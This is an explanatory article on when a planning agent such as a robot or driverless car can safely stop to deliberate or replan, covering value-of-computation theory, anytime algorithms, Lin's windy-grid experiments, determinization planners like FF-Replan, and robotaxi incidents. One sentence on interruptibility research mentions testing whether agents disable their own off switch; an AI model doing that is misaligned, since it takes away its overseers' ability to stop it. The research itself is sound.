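# Where an AI agent can safely pause to deliberate or replan

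## Why stopping to think can be dangerous

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent such as a robot or a driverless car works out in advance how to reach a goal. It plans with a model that is nearly always simpler than the real world, so it eventually meets a situation its plan doesn't cover. It then has to deliberate, or compute what to do next. Deliberation takes time, and spending that time is much more dangerous in some places than in others.

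*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot travelling along a sidewalk beside a street. The robot has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and a 0.02 probability at low speed. Suppose it plans with a model that leaves out sliding, because a model with fewer possible outcomes is faster to solve. The resulting plan doesn't cover what to do in the street, so if the robot slides, it has to sit there while it computes a new plan.

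If the two probabilities apply to each move, and the moves are independent, then ten moves at high speed carry a 65% chance of at least one slide, and ten at low speed about 18%. Going slowly helps a lot, but the robot still has to account for the street. A model without sliding gives the planner no reason to go slowly. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention a similar case, in which a driverless car misses a turn and replans in the middle of the intersection.

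### States, policies and plans

A state is a description of everything relevant at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state it covers. The sidewalk robot's policy doesn't cover states where the robot is in the street.

Researchers often put such problems in the form of a stochastic shortest path problem, or SSP, in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while chance affects what its actions do. An SSP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a start state and one or more goal states. It also has a cost $C(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the robot, $T(\text{sidewalk}, \text{go fast}, \text{street}) = 0.1$. Write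 $V^*(s)$ for the lowest expected cost of getting from $s$ to a goal. The expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards is then

$$Q^*(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

and the best policy takes, in every state, the action with the smallest $Q^*$.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach a goal. The standard definition of a stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem rules out dead ends by requiring at least one policy that reaches a goal from every state with probability 1. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't hold if a truck can crush the robot before it reaches its goal.

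*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) distinguishes offline planners, which try to find an action for every possible state before the agent acts, from online planners, which suspend execution after each action to plan the next one. If the sidewalk robot could plan offline with a complete model, it would have a complete policy and never need to replan. But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem, so a full solution is often infeasible. Many agents therefore plan ahead with a simplified model and replan online when the plan runs out. According to Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, all the techniques of this type that existed when they wrote assumed that the agent could replan in any state.

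### The assumption that the world waits

That assumption rests on a more general one. Lin writes that the conventional model of online planning lets an agent stop and plan without any penalty for the time it takes. To explain what is wrong with this, Lin treats thinking without acting as an action of its own, called NOP (for "no operation"). The conventional model then amounts to setting $T(s,\text{NOP},s) = 1$ and $C(s,\text{NOP}) = 0$ in every state, which means that however long the agent thinks, it stays in the same state and incurs no cost.

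A chess program with no clock can think without its situation changing, but gravity keeps pulling on a drone while it computes, so the drone must either use energy to hold its position or deal with having moved. Lin's other examples are a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches and a space probe on its final approach to a fast comet. Computing uses the rover's power, and the storm may damage the rover if it reasons for too long without protecting itself. The probe needs time to study the comet's surface and plan a safe landing, but if it takes too long, the comet moves out of range. The effect of NOP depends on the problem. It may leave the agent in place for one time step, or it may let a tidal wave carry the agent into another state. For the robot in the street, one possible outcome of NOP is being hit by a car.

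When NOP has outcomes like these, thinking longer can lead to a worse result even though it improves the plan. Metareasoning is reasoning about whether, when and how long to deliberate. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected gain from further deliberation minus all its downsides, including any harm from what happens in the world meanwhile.

Other kinds of planning make much the same assumption. *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (2020), a paper on robots that carry out task plans, notes that plans usually assume the world changes only when the robot acts. Real environments also change on their own, and if a plan contains deadlines or has to synchronize several actions, even a small delay can make it fail. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) points out that temporal planning counts the time an agent takes to carry out its plan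 but not the time it takes to make it. This omission does no harm if the agent plans long before it starts acting, or if planning takes almost no time compared with acting.

An agent short of time could start acting before it has finished planning. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) studies this option. The agent gains time to search for a plan, but it may commit to a wrong action, which is worst when the action can't be undone. Never stopping is therefore no better as a general rule than stopping whenever the agent is unsure.

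### What "safe to pause" can mean

A state in which pausing to deliberate is unsafe is a risky state. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave it to a person to say which states these are. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the person should be looking for, and there are at least three candidates:

- Nothing bad happens while the agent waits, either to the agent or to anybody else.
- The agent can still reach its goal after the wait.
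- A person can take over if the agent cannot go on.

These conditions often go together. A delivery robot parked in a quiet courtyard probably meets all three. But Lin's comet probe could wait unharmed and still fail to achieve its goal.

On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi got stuck on trolley tracks at a level crossing in downtown San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The entry is based on press reports. With the gates down, the warning lights flashing and a train approaching, the car reversed through the gate arm and cleared the tracks. The barrier was damaged, but the register lists no collision.

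An agent can safely wait in a state only if outside events can't turn that state into a dead end, where the goal is out of reach, while the agent does nothing. This is a stricter condition than being able to reach the goal from there now. A car stopped on train tracks can still reach its destination if it starts driving at once. If it first stands still for two minutes to work out a better route, a train may arrive and leave it with no way to get there.

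A small difference in where a vehicle stops can greatly change the danger. ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026) shows an empty car in Austin, Texas, standing between the gate and the tracks while a train passes. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* describes how a Waymo car in Phoenix stopped on the light-rail tracks in January 2026 with a train coming, and the passenger jumped out. A planner that labelled both positions "at the crossing" would not distinguish stopping near the tracks from stopping on them.

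The robot in that headline is relevant to the third meaning. On January 15, 2026, it stood motionless on a railway crossing in Miami until a train destroyed it. A witness in Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026) estimated that it had been there for roughly 15 minutes. Its operator, Coco Robotics, says that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. The company attributed the stop to a hardware failure, so the robot had not paused to think. Still, the case shows why a place shouldn't be considered safe just because someone is watching. That person must also be able to move the machine in time.

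Even when people can help, they may be too slow. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests piled up and the delays added to congestion. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that at about 5 PM requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Between noon and 11 PM, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, under a reporting category for cars that cannot proceed without outside help.

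The figure overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. But more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. So the goal was still within reach in nearly every case, and the company had staff to help, but cars standing at intersections still made the streets worse for everyone else. Waiting for confirmation is harmless on an ordinary evening, but it became harmful when many cars were waiting at once. The harm depended on the length of the queue for confirmation, and nothing at an individual intersection would have revealed that.

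### Who starts the pause

During the blackout, the cars' own software started some of the pauses, such as when a car waited at a dark signal to ask for confirmation. People also stopped or took over cars. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and sped up the parking and recall of its cars, and emergency workers disengaged two cars and moved them by hand. A stop or takeover that a person starts is an interruption, which differs from a pause the agent chooses even if both look the same to a bystander.

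The sidewalk robot's pause is different again because it was forced. The robot slid into the street, where its policy had no action, and had to replan there immediately.

These kinds of pause differ in how much control the agent has over where it stops. An agent that chooses to pause can wait until it has cleared the crossing. When a surprise forces it to replan, it can influence where it stops only by acting beforehand, for instance by going slowly where a slide would put it in the street, or by having an action ready in case it ends up there. When a person interrupts the agent, the person picks the moment, possibly without knowing what the agent is doing. Whether the agent then lets itself be stopped is a separate research question, known as interruptibility. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), for example, tests whether agents trained to avoid side effects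 will disable their own off switch.

An agent that has stopped can still do harm, because doing nothing is an action with consequences, and sometimes it is the worst one available. A common method for preventing side effects is to penalize an agent for changing the world, compared with a baseline in which it does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that doing nothing is not always safe. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, warns that one version of the baseline may incline agents to inaction just when safety requires them to act. On the road, the harm may fall entirely on others. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that driverless cars have blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. A car can do this without damaging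 itself or delaying its own trip by more than a few minutes. Developers may still add pauses with safety in mind; Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution".

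## Weighing the value of more thinking against its cost

An agent that can choose to pause needs a way to judge whether pausing is worth it. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace the idea of weighing the benefits of reasoning against the resources it uses to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, following the axioms of decision theory however much reasoning that takes, from Type II rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent reasoning. A Type II agent will sometimes act on a rough answer because a better one would take too long to find.

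### Better answers that come too late

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes an automated system that looks after a patient in intensive care. The patient's breathing is getting worse, and the system must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The right decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The longer the system runs, the more precisely it can compute that probability, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime.

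Horvitz splits the value of running the computation into two parts. The object-related value is what the answer would be worth if it had taken no time to find. The inference-related value covers the harm done by the computing itself, which here is mainly delay. In this example a physician has specified in advance how quickly delay reduces the value of an answer, as a factor $D(t)$ that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The overall value of an answer that arrives at time $t$ is then

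$$V_c(t) = V_o(t)\,D(t)$$

where $V_o(t)$ is the object-related value. As $V_o$ rises and $D$ falls, their product reaches a peak, and the system should stop there even though more computing would still make the probability more precise.

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer is worth 60 after one minute of computing, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four.

| Minutes of computing | Value if delay did no harm | Value if each minute takes away 10% | Value if each minute takes away 30% |
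| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 64.8 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 65.6 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 95 | 62.3 | 22.8 |

The system should compute for three minutes if the patient is getting worse slowly, but for only one if she is getting worse quickly. If she is getting worse quickly and the system has a stored rule worth 50 that it can apply at once, it shouldn't compute at all.

Horvitz makes the same argument by comparing three methods. A slow simulation is best when there is time for it. When the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, a cruder method that leaves out parts of the medical model does better because its answer improves faster at first. When her blood pressure suddenly collapses, a ready-made default rule may be best. The right amount of thinking can therefore change while the problem stays the same. The curves behind this argument are qualitative sketches, so they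 don't show how often each case comes up in a hospital.

### The value of one more computation

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman turned this into a formula for what they call the expected value of computation. When the two parts of the value simply add up, it is

$$\text{EVC} = \big[\,\mathbb{E}[u_o(\text{after})] - u_o(\text{now})\,\big] - \big[\,u_i(\text{after}) - u_i(\text{now})\,\big]$$

The first bracket is how much better the agent expects its decision to be, and the second is the extra cost of getting there.

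Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure, in which case she needs a mechanical ventilator immediately, or she may only be in mild distress. A needless ventilator is dangerous too, since a patient with severe lung disease can take a long time to come off it and may catch pneumonia meanwhile. Let $G$ be how much the ventilator helps a patient in respiratory failure, and $L$ how much it harms one who isn't. If $p$ is the probability of failure, the ventilator is the better choice when $pG > (1-p)L$, or

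$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G = 90$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is 10%. Suppose the system's current estimate is 50%, and no further computing could bring it below 30%. More computing would make the estimate more accurate, but it has no value because it couldn't change the decision. Delay also raises the threshold, because the ventilator helps a patient in respiratory failure less the longer she goes untreated. If $G$ drops to 40, the threshold rises to 20%.

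The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a general version of this idea in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their value of a computation (VOC) as how much the agent's decision is expected to improve if it performs that computation and then continues as well as possible, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should act as soon as no computation has a positive value. According to *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of their book, Russell and Wefald assumed that the agent knows what its external actions will lead to and is unsure only how good those outcomes are. This assumption fails for a robot standing in traffic, which doesn't know what will happen if it stays there.

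Working out what "continuing as well as possible" would involve is hard, so researchers often use a one-step, or myopic, rule. The agent decides as if it could perform at most one more computation before acting. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that, if every computation has the same fixed cost, an agent following this rule never keeps computing when the ideal rule would have it stop. It may stop too early, however, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

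A robot, for example, has a familiar route worth 10 and a shortcut worth 30 if it fits through both of two gaps and −20 otherwise. Each gap has an independent 50% chance of being wide enough. The robot can compute from the map whether a gap is wide enough, but each check subtracts 1 from the value it gets. Checking only one gap can't change its choice, because even if that gap is wide enough, the shortcut's expected value is only 5. So under the one-step rule it computes nothing. But if it checks the first gap, and then the second whenever the first is wide enough, it has a 25% chance of finding a route that is better by 20. The checks subtract 1.5 on average, so the plan's expected gain over the familiar route is $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$.

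Hay and colleagues also found that an ideal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 12 and each computation costs 2, the average is at most six. A single run can exceed this limit. In one of their examples, a run can last for any length of time, though longer runs are increasingly unlikely. Where waiting is dangerous, the rare long runs may matter more than the average.

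In a recent restatement of the theory, *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that, if we ignore its cost, one more computation can never make the agent's expected decision worse, because the agent can always disregard the result and do what it would have done anyway. Tuisov limits the theory to computations that don't change the outside world, and explicitly excludes agents that deliberate in the middle of acting. The proof needs this limit because the action the agent would have taken may no longer be available when it finishes computing. For example, a gap in the traffic may close while a robot in the street is deliberating.

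### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can only choose when to stop thinking if its planner can return an answer at that point. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term anytime algorithm for a procedure that returns some answer whenever it stops and whose answers improve predictably as it runs. The agent can also suspend such a procedure and resume it later with little overhead. For example, a route planner might find a crude route almost immediately and then keep shortening it.

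Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to identify each one and respond before the object reaches the end of the belt. It is more likely to identify an object correctly if it analyses the image for longer. It sometimes has plenty of time, but has less for each object when several arrive together.

To divide its time well, the robot needs to know how quickly each analysis improves. Dean and Boddy call this relation between computing time and the value of the answer a performance profile. A conventional algorithm's profile is a single step, because its answer is worth nothing until it finishes. Many anytime algorithms have diminishing returns. If all the profiles have this shape, a simple method comes very close to the best possible schedule. Dean and Boddy divide time into small slices and, working backwards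 from the last deadline, give each slice to the object whose analysis would gain the most value from it, considering only objects that are still on the belt at that time.

Dean and Boddy list several assumptions behind this analysis, including that the robot's response takes no time and that more deliberation always makes the response more valuable. They then relax these assumptions. If all that matters is the total time spent thinking and responding, the robot should stop thinking once another second of thought would shorten its response by less than a second. If the world is changing, longer deliberation can make the response worse, because the observations behind it go out of date. The robot then has to decide when to take its sensor readings, since later readings are fresher but leave less time to think about them.

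### Checking progress and deciding when to stop

A performance profile describes a planner's typical behaviour, but any given run may be faster or slower. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, compare two ways of dealing with this. The agent can fix the planner's running time in advance, which works well if the planner's progress and the urgency are predictable. Otherwise, it is better to monitor the planner and decide when to stop as it runs.

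Monitoring requires a more detailed profile, which gives the probability $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$ that an answer of quality $q_i$ will have quality $q_j$ after a further time $\Delta t$. Let $U(q,t)$ be the value of acting at time $t$ on an answer of quality $q$. The one-step estimate of the value of continuing is

$$\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)\,U(q_j, t+\Delta t) - U(q_i, t)$$

and the agent continues while this is positive. Hansen and Zilberstein show that this rule is optimal if the check itself takes negligible time and if, once another step isn't worth taking, no later step would be. The second condition holds when the improvements get smaller as the answer gets better and each further moment of delay costs at least as much as the one before.

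Those conditions are reasonable for many calculations, but events in the outside world can break them. A car waiting for a truck to pass may be in danger for three seconds and safe afterwards. The one-step rule could make it stop planning just before it becomes safe to continue. The planner can also break the conditions. Hansen and Zilberstein mention a method for probabilistic reasoning whose results barely improve at first and then improve a lot, so a one-step rule can stop it too soon.

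Their remedy is to work backwards from the last possible stopping time, using

$$V(q_i,t) = \max\Big\{\,U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)\,V(q_j, t+\Delta t)\Big\}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the better option, stopping or continuing, if the agent also chooses well at every later step. With the two gaps, this calculation would show that the first check is worthwhile because of the second. The agent can do the calculation in advance and look up the result in a table by quality level and time, so it spends almost no time on metareasoning when time is short.

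Checking progress may itself take substantial computation, so Hansen and Zilberstein add a penalty for each check and let the agent choose how long to run the planner before the next one. It can also be hard to know how good the current answer is. A delivery tour of length 260 is excellent if the shortest possible tour is 250 and poor if it is 100, but the agent doesn't know the shortest length until it has solved the problem.

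Hansen and Zilberstein also extend their method to changing environments, but they treat a single decision, where the agent thinks, stops and then acts. An agent on its way to a goal has to choose between thinking and acting at every step, and what it does now affects how dangerous it will be to think later.

### Putting the planner and the world in one model

Lin, whose co-authors include Horvitz, addresses this longer problem. The starting point is a stochastic shortest path problem with the thinking action NOP, as described above. Lin then makes the planner part of the state. A combined state is a pair $(s,\chi)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\chi$ is everything about the planner's progress so far, including its partial results. The agent always has some plan, which may be no better than random at first, and $f(s,\chi)$ is the action that this plan recommends in $s$. At each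 step the agent has two options:

- It can take the recommended action. The world changes as it normally would after that action, and the planner stays exactly as it was.
- It can take NOP. The planner runs for one more step, and the world changes according to $T(s,\text{NOP},s')$.

Each action the agent chooses, including NOP, incurs a cost $C(s,a)$. The agent can think only by choosing NOP, so it can't improve its plan while it acts. Lin notes that a more general version would allow some thinking during every action. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* lets search and movement overlap, but it also counts the cost of "identity actions", in which the agent stays where it is.

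The value of computation is now the difference between two expected costs:

$$\text{VOC}(s,\chi) = Q^*\big((s,\chi), f(s,\chi)\big) - Q^*\big((s,\chi), \text{NOP}\big)$$

The first term is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent acts now, and the second is the expected cost if it thinks now. Both assume that it chooses well from then on. If the difference is positive, thinking has the lower expected cost, so the agent should think. There is no separate penalty for time. If a wave might carry the agent away while it thinks, the second term already includes that possibility and the cost of getting back.

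This setup requires the agent to have an action available in every state. The sidewalk robot had none for the street, so it would need a default action, such as moving back towards the kerb, before NOP could be compared with anything.

### Why the exact value is out of reach

Lin proves that the combined problem can be solved in time at most polynomial in the time the planner takes to solve the original problem. The procedure in the proof is to run the planner to the end, record every configuration it passes through, pair each of these with every state of the world, and solve the resulting problem with a standard method.

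But "at most polynomially harder" can still be far too slow. If the planner takes a million steps and the combined problem takes the square of that, the agent needs a trillion steps. The recipe also makes the agent finish planning before it can decide whether planning is worthwhile, so the decision comes too late to save any planning time. Lin doesn't prove that every method must work this way, but can't rule it out without knowing more about the planner. The agent would also have to know beforehand how its planner will progress, which it normally doesn't.

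Metareasoning itself takes time, so the agent should consider how much of it to do. That decision also takes reasoning and time, and so on without end. Horvitz noted this "infinite analytical regress" in a 1987 footnote and concluded that experience or rules of thumb would have to set a limit. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) address one level of the problem. Time spent on metareasoning is no longer available for carrying out a solution, so they ask how the agent should divide its resources between the two.

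Developers can build a working agent without resolving the regress if the metareasoning takes so little computation that there is little point in reasoning about it. Lin's practical method is designed to meet this condition.

### An estimate from shrinking upper bounds

Lin first assumes that if the agent thinks now, it will never think again. This is another one-step rule, and it ignores what the agent could gain from later thinking. But the agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still decide to think later.

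The agent still has to predict how much one round of thinking will improve the plan. Lin uses an anytime planner called Bounded RTDP (real-time dynamic programming), which simulates trips to the goal. For each action, the planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of taking that action and then continuing to the goal. With a suitable starting value, these bounds never rise as the planner runs. The planner recommends the action with the lowest upper bound, so thinking changes the recommendation when another action's bound drops below that of the current choice.

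Lin assumes that the next drop in a bound will be no larger than the last one, since improvements usually shrink as the planner approaches the true costs. In the more successful of two versions, each bound falls by a fraction $\rho$ of its last drop, where $\rho$ is the same for all bounds and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose action A has an upper bound of 50 and last fell by 2, while action B has an upper bound of 52 and last fell by 8. After another round of thinking, the bounds will be $50 - 2\rho$ and $52 - 8\rho$. B becomes the better choice if $\rho$ is more than 1/3, so there is a 2/3 chance that the agent will change its mind. The average saving over sticking with A is

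$$\int_{1/3}^{1} (6\rho - 2)\,d\rho = \frac{4}{3}$$

If the state doesn't change while the agent thinks, the agent should think when a round of thinking costs 1 and take A when it costs 2. When NOP can move the agent, the agent does this calculation for each state it might end up in and weights the results by their probabilities. Lin speeds up the calculation by considering only the two most promising actions in each state. Its running time then grows in proportion to the number of actions and the number of states NOP can lead to.

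The method can't make an estimate in a state where the agent hasn't yet seen any bound fall, so the agent thinks for one round to get a first observation. This is sensible if thinking uses few resources, but hazardous otherwise.

### Four windy grids

Lin tested the method in four 100-by-100 grid worlds, each with the goal in the upper right corner and winds that push the agent. For each condition, Lin ran every metareasoning method 1,000 times and averaged the cost of reaching the goal. The comparison methods included planning only at the start, for a fixed number of rounds, and planning at each step with a fixed probability.

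The table compares the expected cost of the agent's crude starting policy with that of the best policy. The ratio is an upper limit on how much metareasoning could help, because the best policy's cost doesn't include the thinking needed to find it.

| World | What happens during NOP | Starting policy | Best policy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic, varying the cost of thinking | The agent stays in place | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
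| Stochastic, varying the cost of acting | The agent stays in place | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Traps | The agent stays in place, at a high cost in the first cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| DynamicNOP-1 | The wind moves the agent | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| DynamicNOP-2 | The wind moves the agent, but a helpful wind blows along the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the Stochastic world, Lin varied the costs of thinking and acting between 1 and 15. The new method did better than every comparison method at every setting. It also needed no tuning, whereas the best fixed amount of planning depended on the costs.

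Traps is the closest of the four to the problem of finding a good place to stop. In the first cell, thinking and acting each cost 100. Everywhere else, thinking costs 10 and acting costs 11. The agent can't avoid the cost of leaving the first cell, but it saves 90 on each round of thinking that it puts off until it has left. Lin's agent thought for one round in the first cell, which the method requires because it has no observations yet, and then moved to where thinking cost less. The comparison method that could think only at the start did very badly. Lin's agent worked out from the costs in its model that the first cell was a bad place to think, without anyone having labelled it as one.

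In DynamicNOP-1, an agent that thinks for a few steps in a row can drift into a region that is extremely hard to leave. Winds along the bottom row and up the right-hand column lead to the goal, but nearly everywhere else the wind blows away from it. Lin's method gained little here, and planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to the best possible. The new method did well in many runs, but in some the agent thought for longer and the wind carried it into a cell it had never visited. It had no observations there, so it had to think again, and meanwhile the wind carried it into another unfamiliar cell. A few such runs raised the average cost considerably.

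DynamicNOP-2 adds a wind along the top row that blows towards the goal, so an agent that drifts to the wrong side can still get back quickly. The method did much better there, even though the table shows less room for improvement from the starting cell. The added wind made it easier for the agent to recover from thinking at the wrong moment.

Lin tried replacing the one-step assumption with looking several rounds of thinking ahead, but found that this did worse because errors in the predicted bounds built up from one round to the next. Lin suggests that learning more about how a particular planner progresses might help.

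These results show that an agent can consider how dangerous a place is when deciding whether to think there, at least in small worlds where it knows the odds. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because Lin's worlds have no dead ends and the agent's model of the wind was correct. An agent that drifts away from the goal incurs a larger penalty but can always still reach it.

### When the model leaves out the danger

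Return to the robot on the sidewalk. Suppose that if it acts now, its expected cost of reaching the goal is 20. A second of thought would cost 1 and bring the remaining cost down to 17, a saving of 3. On the sidewalk, where nothing else happens during that second,

$$\text{VOC} = 20 - (1 + 17) = +2$$

and the robot should think. Now put it in the street with the same costs. During each second that it stands there, it has a 5% chance of being in a collision, which would add a loss of 100. Assume for the moment that it avoids this risk by moving at once. Then

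$$\text{VOC} = 20 - (1 + 17 + 0.05 \times 100) = -3$$

and it should move. The new plan would be just as good as on the sidewalk, and the computing just as cheap. Only the place is different.

The danger of thinking matters only relative to the danger of acting. If moving off immediately also carried a 4% chance of the same collision, the expected loss would be 24 for acting and 23 for thinking, so the value of thinking would be +1. So a robot may be right to pause in a dangerous place if every way out is nearly as dangerous.

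In the original case, where moving is safe, the decision depends on whether the chance of a collision is above or below 2%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.2%. So when an accident would cause a very large loss, the agent needs a good estimate of a small probability, which is hard to get from experience.

Now suppose the robot plans with a simplified model that leaves out collisions. The model gives +2 both in the street and on the sidewalk, so the robot stops to think in both places. Better metareasoning wouldn't help, because +2 is the correct answer for the world the model describes. If each further second of thought still appeared worthwhile, the robot might stand in the street for ten seconds, and at a 5% risk per second it would have a 40% chance of being hit.

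## How simplified models force an agent to replan

The sidewalk robot has to replan in the street because it plans with a reduced model, which leaves out some possible outcomes of actions, in this case sliding. The most extreme reduced model is a determinization, which gives every action a single certain result.

Determinization became popular because FF-Replan, a planner that ignored probabilities, unexpectedly won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. The competition tested planners on problems where actions could go wrong, and most entrants used methods that reason about probabilities. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of the program in *FF-Replan*. They also ran a later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, where it did better than the official winner, although it wasn't an official entry.

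### Planning as if outcomes were certain

FF-Replan works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the problem so that every action has a certain outcome.
2. It passes the rewritten problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a sequence of actions leading to the goal.
3. It carries out these actions one at a time and checks whether each leads to the state the plan predicted.
4. If it finds itself in a state the plan doesn't cover, it runs FF again from there, using the same rewritten problem.

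This works well when mistakes are easy to repair. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, an agent stacks blocks into a tower and sometimes drops one. The dropped block lands on the table, and FF replans from there. On one of the larger Blocksworld problems in the 2004 competition, FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials. The only other entrants that succeeded at all had either learned from the problem description beforehand or used knowledge supplied by people.

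Replanning remains common. In *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) describe it as a strong baseline and introduce GurobiPlan, a planner that replaces each random quantity with its average. For the sidewalk robot, a 0.1 probability of sliding would become a tenth of a slide, which can't happen.

### Keeping one outcome or all of them

The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. This simplification fails when the agent can only make progress through an unlikely outcome. In one travel problem, each step of a journey ended with an action that rarely succeeded, so the agent had to repeat it until it worked. Because the most likely outcome was failure, the simplified problem contained no route to the goal, and FF-Replan failed in all 30 trials.

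The later version turns each possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose what happens. The sidewalk robot would have one action for "go fast and stay on the sidewalk" and another for "go fast and slide into the street". It would normally plan to use the first, but if its goal were across the street, it might plan to slide. The later version succeeded in all 30 trials of the travel problem.

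Yoon and colleagues point out that this version acts only if its plan has some chance of reaching the goal. But that chance may be tiny, because the planner treats an outcome with a 1% probability the same as one with a 99% probability.

### Surprises that replanning can't repair

Replanning is useful only if the agent can still reach its goal after the surprise. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, analysed which problems require a planner to take probabilities into account. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their analysis, gives three conditions:

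- There is more than one path to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it follows.
- Somewhere on the way, the agent can choose between actions that might all lead to the goal but carry different risks of a dead end.

In one example, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If she calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. If she climbs down without it, she has a 40% chance of falling and breaking her neck. Calling for help is clearly better, but a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and chooses to climb, because that plan is shorter. A planner that turns each outcome into a separate action also chooses to climb, since it can select "climb and land safely", and replanning can't help her if she falls.

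A third kind of determinization gets this example right. It also turns each outcome into an action, but gives an outcome of probability $p$ a cost of $-\ln p$. Climbing down safely then costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and calling for help costs $-\ln 1 = 0$. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the single most likely path to the goal.

A planner that follows the single most likely path to the goal may not choose the safest action. Suppose action A reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. Action B has three equally likely results, all of which lead to the goal with certainty. The best path through A has a probability of 50%, and the best path through B only 33%. The planner therefore chooses A, even though B always reaches the goal.

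FF-Replan's competition results show the same weakness. In a driving problem from 2004, only one of two routes had spare tires, so a flat tire on the other could leave the car stranded for good. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while one rival succeeded in all 30. In a similar problem in 2006, the later version succeeded in 82% of trials. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the 2006 problems didn't require a careful choice of route and that in others the car reached the goal by luck, so a high success rate doesn't show that a planner can avoid dead ends.

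Yoon and colleagues also simulated each available action several times, using FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and then took the action with the best average result. The simulations included the outcomes that the plan ignored. This method significantly improved performance in a version of Blocksworld where blocks can explode, but the agent has to compute more before it acts.

The three conditions leave out how long replanning takes. A dropped block will stay on the table for as long as the planner needs. A robot that slides into the street could drive straight back to the sidewalk, so the slide isn't a dead end, and the sidewalk problem looks suitable for replanning unless the model also includes what can happen while the robot stands still. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that uses a planetary rover as its example, lists safety, lost opportunities,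 dead ends and the processing power needed as separate drawbacks of replanning.

### Extending the plan until surprises are rare

An agent can also prepare for some surprises before it starts. The planner RFF (Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes, 2010) begins with a plan from a determinization. It then looks for states outside the plan that the agent might reach by chance, plans from those states in the same way, and adds the new plans to the original. RFF repeats this until the probability of leaving the enlarged plan is below a chosen threshold, $\rho$ (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019, *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*).

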